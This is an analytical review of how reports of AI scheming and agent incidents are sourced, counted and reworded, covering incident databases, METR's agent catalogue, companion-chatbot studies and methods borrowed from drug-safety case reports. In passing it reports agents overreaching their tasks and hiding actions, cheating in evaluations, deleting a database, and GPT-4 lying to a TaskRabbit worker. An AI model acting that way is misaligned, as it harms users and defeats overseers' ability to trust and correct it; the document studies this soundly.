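Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, whereas the Observatory recorded 464 in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues see such gaps as evidence that databases built largely from news stories miss many technical failures. They are probably right, but the two collections also have different entry requirements. One user's screenshot can be enough for the Observatory, while a news-based database usually requires press coverage. The AI Incident Database also covers many kinds of harm unrelated to scheming, so neither collection is a subset of the other.

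### How the wording hardens

The July figure came from posts on X in which users described their own experiences. The description had become much more definite by the time the figure reached an international incident monitor.

The Observatory's terms account for part of the change. According to Eastern Eye, it counts a case as loss of control when clear evidence points to scheming or something close to it. This closely matches what the earlier study called a scheming-related incident, but the new name sounds more serious. In that study, the loss of control that worried researchers was a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In one of the Observatory's recent cases, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list so that its user could attend a morning class. Nothing in the account suggests that the user couldn't have switched the agent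 off.

News coverage then varied, even within one outlet. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) wrote of "more than 300 reported incidents", used "allegedly" for the examples, and warned that the figures relied on posts on X. On the same day, the outlet's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) described "cases of AI systems slipping their users' control" and "rogue AI models". It mentioned the reliance on user reports, but placed those reports alongside incidents from other sources, including actions by two models against people and organisations during a security test.

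Some retellings also changed who was speaking. The Observatory had called for governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services. PhoneArena reported that "UK regulators are calling for emergency measures". The Observatory receives government money, but it is a project of a think tank and doesn't regulate anyone.

The last step was an entry in a public incident monitor, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, which states that over 300 real-world incidents were reported in which AI systems "escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions, or acted harmfully". It classifies the story as an incident because of "multiple realized harms", including "injury to persons via cyberattacks". The coverage of the Observatory's findings describes no cyberattack that injured a person. The claim probably came from a news article that mixed user reports with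 security tests, as the second article in The News International did.

The entry labels this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the official view of the OECD. Someone who copies a sentence into a report or slide can easily leave out both warnings. Citing the OECD would then seem to add an independent authority, although the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds incidents in news articles. If a researcher finds the July figure in four places, all four are repeating the same count of posts.

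The monitor's treatment of the original study shows how much its classifications depend on a journalist's phrasing. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* lists 15 articles about the study, all covering the same 698 incidents. Each article has its own AI-generated classification. Fourteen received the label "incident", which means that harm had occurred. The other, from The Cool Down, received the label "hazard" because "no direct harm has been reported".

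Numbers can also change in retelling. Sina's text correctly gives the July increase as 93.67%, but its headline swaps two digits to give 93.76%. The headline also says that 1,664 incidents were recorded in 2026, whereas the text says only that the Observatory had identified 1,664 by August 9. If that total includes incidents from late 2025, when the study's data begin, the headline and the English-language stories that repeat "in 2026" are wrong. It is safer to take the figure from the Observatory.

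### Two studies of companion chatbots

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, a study of the companion chatbot Replika, started with 110,258 posts and 40,243 images from a Reddit forum. The researchers used the text in the images to develop a taxonomy of six categories of harmful behaviour: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations.

The study treats screenshots as authentic records of conversations. Most of them probably are, because few people would bother to forge an ordinary chat with a virtual friend. But "authentic" is too strong a word for a collection that nobody has checked, and it can suggest that the screenshots are complete as well as accurate.

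A taxonomy can still be sound if some of its examples are false. Researchers need genuine cases to show that a category exists, so a few forgeries among hundreds of varied examples would not undermine it, but they might undermine a category based on only three screenshots.

Role-play is a more serious problem, because Replika users often write scenes with the chatbot. A threat could be unprovoked abuse or a line in a thriller that the user began ten messages earlier. Only unprovoked abuse clearly belongs in a taxonomy of harm, so coders need the earlier messages to classify the threat.

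Percentages are harder to defend than categories. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), which also examines conversations with companion chatbots, reports a figure of 26.78%, but only for dialogues that users chose to share. The share among all dialogues could be much lower or higher, depending on what people like to post. If users were five times as likely to share a dialogue of the kind being counted as any other, a true share of about 7% would appear as 26.78%. If embarrassment made them half as likely to share it, the true share would be about 42%. The two decimal places reflect careful counting but don't reduce this uncertainty.

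### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

A smaller collection can have better evidence for each case. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, took none of them from anonymous posts.

| Source | Incidents | Who held the original record |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 | METR |
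| Public documents from Anthropic | 21 | Anthropic |
| A public blog post from OpenAI | 3 | OpenAI |
| Private disclosures by companies | 2 | Companies that METR doesn't name |

For its own 18 incidents, METR has the transcripts and knows what the agent was asked to do. This removes most of the doubts a screenshot would raise, such as whether the words are real, which model wrote them and what came before. For the other 26, readers depend on a description from a company that has the full log but also an interest in protecting its reputation. METR notes that the public material is often very brief, which makes an incident harder to grade and interpret.

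METR rates each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Two scales are more informative than a single score because an agent can do something drastic openly. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. Screenshots could hardly support that last finding, since users seldom see the monitoring.

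The ratings still involve interpretation. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, placed each incident within its severity tier, and a word such as "knowingly" attributes a state of mind to the agent. But with a full transcript, another researcher can check whether the agent wrote that an action was forbidden before taking it.

Neither the catalogue nor the Observatory can be used to calculate a rate of incidents. METR found more than 100 solutions in its evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and included the incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the remaining incidents more relevant to ordinary use, but evaluations still differ from customers' projects. METR also warns that companies may have missed more severe incidents or not reported them.

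The company totals show the effect of disclosure particularly clearly. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and 13 of those concerned one model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had seven times as many incidents in this group as OpenAI. That difference is at least as consistent with Anthropic having described more of its incidents in enough detail for METR to include them as with its agents misbehaving more often. A company that published nothing would have had no incidents in this part of the catalogue.

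## Which claims each kind of evidence can support

METR's catalogue is good evidence of what particular agents did, but poor evidence of which company's agents misbehave most. Other sources are just as uneven in what they can support, so a researcher has to check whether each claim suits the kind of evidence behind it. The table rates a single item of each kind of evidence, found with a public complaint. A "full log" here means all the input and output, including hidden instructions and discarded replies, supplied by someone who had no chance to alter it.

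| Claim | Paraphrase | Quotation | Screenshot | Shared link | Full log | Provider confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model produced it | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| This model did so unprompted | None | None | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Only if it covers the input |
| It happens at a given rate | None | None | None | None | None | Only with a count and a denominator |
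| It is rising | None | None | None | None | None | Only with comparable rates for both dates |
| One model is worse | None | None | None | None | None | Only with comparable rates for both models |
| The model intended it | None | None | None | None | Weak | Weak |

Paraphrases and quotations have the same ratings because quotation marks don't guarantee exact wording, though a quotation that looks copied and pasted deserves a little more trust.

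A full log is the best record of a conversation, but it can't support a rate because it covers only one.

A provider's confirmation supports only the claims the company chose to confirm. When Google acknowledged the AI Overview about eating rocks, it confirmed that the answer had appeared, but not how many people had seen it.

The cell for a full log and intent is the hardest to justify. Suppose the log for the lease shows that the software returned an error for page 11, and that the model then wrote "I have read all 14 pages". The model's input contradicted its reply, which looks more like a lie than overlooking a fee would. But the model might write that sentence whatever document it was given. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that an agent deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. They compare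 this with a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call may be a mistake, so an observer has to see whether the calls repeatedly favour the player. A researcher could give the model many documents with unreadable pages and check whether it claims to have read every page more often when the claim would help it finish the task.

### Combining evidence with likelihood ratios

Several weak or moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. A likelihood ratio measures how much each one contributes:

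likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a screenshot is genuine, meaning that a model produced the words in it. That is a probability of 20%. The poster then supplies a shared link with the same words. If half of the people with genuine screenshots would do this, but only 1% of forgers would manage it by getting the model to repeat the invented words, the ratio is 50:

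1/4 × 50 = 12.5

The odds are now 12.5 to 1, or about 93%.

This probability depends heavily on both inputs. With a ratio of 10 instead of 50, it would be 71%. With the original ratio and starting odds of 1 to 99, it would be only 34%. A researcher who publishes a figure such as 93% should therefore publish the inputs too. Some evidence barely changes the odds. With the pass rates assumed earlier, a successful rerun has a ratio of only 1.5, which would raise the original 20% to 27%.

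Each claim also needs its own likelihood ratio. If the link shows only one reply, a user who told the model to confess could have shared it as easily as a user who didn't. The link's ratio for the claim that the confession was unprompted is therefore about 1, so the link doesn't change the odds of that claim.

A researcher can multiply the ratios for two pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Ten reposts of the same image add nothing, because people repost a convincing fake as readily as a real screenshot. Someone who gave each repost a ratio of 2 would wrongly multiply the odds by 1,024, turning odds of 1 to 4 into 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

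Ten users' reports of the same reply are better evidence than one user's report, but they may not be fully independent. If the users had all read the original post, they may have copied its leading question or expected its answer.

The AI Incident Database prevents some of this double counting. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to add a second outlet's story, or a later lawsuit, to the event's existing record instead of creating a new one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged the many retellings of the story about the OpenClaw agent and a user's emails. That story appears to be the event that Atherton lists under a single number, Incident 1542.

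### The dispute over anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that research on AI scheming relies too much on anecdotes. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers wrote down impressive examples like this without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

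A published experiment, like a cropped screenshot, can hide how much a person prompted the model's behavior. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the model pretending to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which couldn't browse. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so readers can't tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

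The criticism is mainly of laboratory work, where researchers at least have the transcripts. It applies even more strongly to posts by strangers.

The usual reply is that one authenticated case proves that a behaviour is possible and suggests what to test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use individual incidents in this way, and analyse trends such as the 4.9-fold rise separately. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that anecdotes can illustrate a risk, but want researchers to report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. They quote one set of researchers who called their single example an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice, but warn that later papers and news stories tend to drop such caveats.

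A genuine record of a model's behavior proves that the behavior is possible, but that can be worth very little. A language model gives some probability to almost any sentence, so researchers learn almost nothing new from a genuine screenshot of "Yes. I lied to you". An authenticated log of an agent deleting a database against instructions is more informative, because the agent had to issue commands that worked and any safeguards had to fail.

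A single case can also refute a claim that something never happens. Google denied that any AI Overview had ever given dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant. One authenticated copy of such an overview would prove Google wrong, however rare such overviews were.

Some people defend anecdotes by arguing that safety research should look for the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues reply that without replication, nobody can tell an underlying tendency from random variation. This is a good objection to the claim that a model tends to scheme, but a less convincing reason to delay precautions. After Replit's agent deleted one customer's database, the company had good reason to change the agent, whether or not it would have done the same thing again.

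### How medicine uses single cases

Doctors have long published case reports, which are detailed accounts of individual patients. Their main role is to reveal harms that nobody was looking for. *Information about ADRs explored by pharmacovigilance approaches*, a review of research on antibiotics, anti-inflammatory painkillers and antidepressants, found that only case reports and spontaneous reports, not more rigorous study designs, had revealed previously unknown adverse drug reactions.

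Case reports can also contribute to major decisions. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers withdrawals from 1953 to 2013, and case reports formed part of the evidence for 71% of them. That share has fallen from 85% in the 1950s to 64% in the 1990s and 35% since 2000, although the last figure is based on relatively few products.

But a published case doesn't always lead to a test. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* followed up 56 newly suspected reactions to 24 drugs. Later articles had cited the original reports a median of seven times, but none had evaluated or validated the suspected reaction in detail. Similarly, a screenshot may be cited often without anyone having checked it.

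Doctors also grade how likely it is that a drug caused a particular patient's reaction. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes a widely used scale from the WHO's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala. The table shows three of its grades and how a researcher might adapt them to the claim that a model did something unprompted.

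| Grade | Drug reaction | Behaviour of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | The timing makes a connection improbable | The log shows that the user asked for it, or the model wasn't available on that date |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could explain the reaction | The record fits, but a missing prompt or hidden instructions could explain the behaviour |
| Probable | The timing fits and nothing else explains the reaction | A full log contains nothing that explains the behaviour |

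The confession in the lease post would be "possible" at best. So would the matplotlib agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, because its owner could have ordered it.

The Naranjo scale is more detailed and assigns points for the answers to ten questions. *Polymyalgia Rheumatica (PMR) and Polymyalgia Rheumatica-like (PMR-like) Manifestations in Cancer Patients* applies it to published cases of patients who developed an inflammatory condition after immunotherapy. One case received two points because the symptoms followed the drug and two because the doctors had excluded other causes. It received one point each for earlier conclusive reports, for improvement after the patient stopped the drug and received treatment, and for objective evidence. The total of 7 counts as "probable". The case received no points for the question about giving the drug again, because the doctors hadn't done so. The equivalent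 for a chatbot is a rerun, which is usually much safer than giving a patient the drug again.

Two cases with the same total can lack different evidence, so a researcher who adapts the scale should publish the answers as well as the score. A few medical cases hardly need a score, such as when a pathologist finds deposits of a drug in a patient's tissue and nobody needs a further study to show where they came from. Similarly, a log containing the command that deleted a folder, together with proof that the folder disappeared at that moment, is direct evidence of what the agent did.

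When drug regulators find a statistical signal, someone still has to read the individual cases. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls the written narratives essential to this review, but says there is no gold standard for it. It adds that the public can download the standardised fields of the FDA's older database but not the narratives, because of patients' privacy. Researchers who study chatbots, by contrast, have plenty of narratives but few standardised details.

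Medical researchers have tried to make case reports more complete. *Case reports in medical education* describes a 13-item checklist, published in 2013, for writing up a case.

### Rules for wording and disclosure

A short set of rules would prevent many of the errors that creep in when people summarise posts about chatbots.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the form of evidence | A chatbot confessed to lying about a lease. | A forum user posted a cropped screenshot containing the line "Yes. I lied to you." |
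| Put "reportedly" only where there is doubt | The agent reportedly deleted the database because it panicked. | The agent deleted the database and later wrote that it had "panicked". |
| Publish the unknowns | An AI model decided to attack a software maintainer. | An attack on a software maintainer appeared on an AI agent's blog. The agent's owner denies ordering it, and nobody knows which model wrote it. |
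| State the denominator, or say that there isn't one | Scheming by AI rose 4.9-fold in five months. | Monthly reports on X that met the study's criteria rose 4.9-fold. The number of AI sessions in each month is unknown. |
| Describe the behaviour before the motive | The model lied about reading the lease. | According to the user, the model wrote that it had read all 14 pages. Nobody has checked which pages it received. |

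Writers can easily overuse "reportedly", and if every sentence contains it, readers can't tell the confirmed facts from the doubtful ones. According to Atherton and McGregor, editors at the AI Incident Database use "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" for claims that rest on a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit. Once a company admits an event, or a court or regulator makes a formal finding, the editors state the claim directly. If the parties settle without an admission, the editors still call the underlying wrongdoing "alleged".

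A sentence that makes two claims can need two qualifiers. A title in Atherton's list reads "Purportedly AI-Generated Image Reportedly Misled Daejeon Authorities Searching for Escaped Wolf Neukgu". "Purportedly" expresses doubt about whether AI made the image, while "reportedly" applies to the claim that the image misled anyone. Better evidence for one claim could justify dropping its qualifier but not the other.

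### Incident records and flaw-report forms

The AI Incident Database records public allegations of harm or near harm and doesn't rule on whether each one is true. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes uncertainty as unavoidable in this work, including about the cause, the extent of the harm and the technical details. Under the database's current guide, editors should therefore prefer a court filing, official investigation or company disclosure that directly establishes the event, then independent reporting. They can use a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it, but should avoid screenshots whose origin can't be traced. They usually leave their own interpretation of intent out of the description, and they may not use the style of a system's output to guess which company built it.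 If the model is unknown, they state this in a standard note.

The guide also warns researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Such counts can reflect where people searched. For example, the batch that Atherton describes contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, largely because Atherton noticed some local election coverage and searched for earlier cases.

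These rules produce a careful public record, but by the time an editor reads a news story, the user may have deleted the conversation. A flaw-report form can ask for the details sooner. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

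The forms range from seven fields in one of OpenAI's to 53 in one from the research organisation MITRE. People who report flaws want short forms, but recipients want detail, so Longpre and colleagues designed a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. Users can add steps to reproduce the problem, which would include the prompts, and attach evidence files with descriptions. They can also give a session identifier, which lets the company find its own log. For the lease post, that identifier would be more useful than the screenshot, provided the company had kept the log.

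Only three of the 12 existing systems accept anonymous reports, which may deter someone whose conversation is embarrassing. The new form lets users create and download a report without the site storing it, then decide whom to send it to. Security researchers who tried early versions complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, and the designers fixed this.

Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether their form leads to more or better reports. The session identifier and the steps to reproduce the problem are optional, so many users may skip them. The form also has no separate field for custom instructions or memory. A researcher who adapts it for ordinary chatbot users could add three questions: whether the user copied the model's words or remembered them, how many times they edited the prompt or regenerated the reply, and which custom instructions and memory settings were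 on. Each question should allow "unknown", because users may guess if they have to fill in a field.
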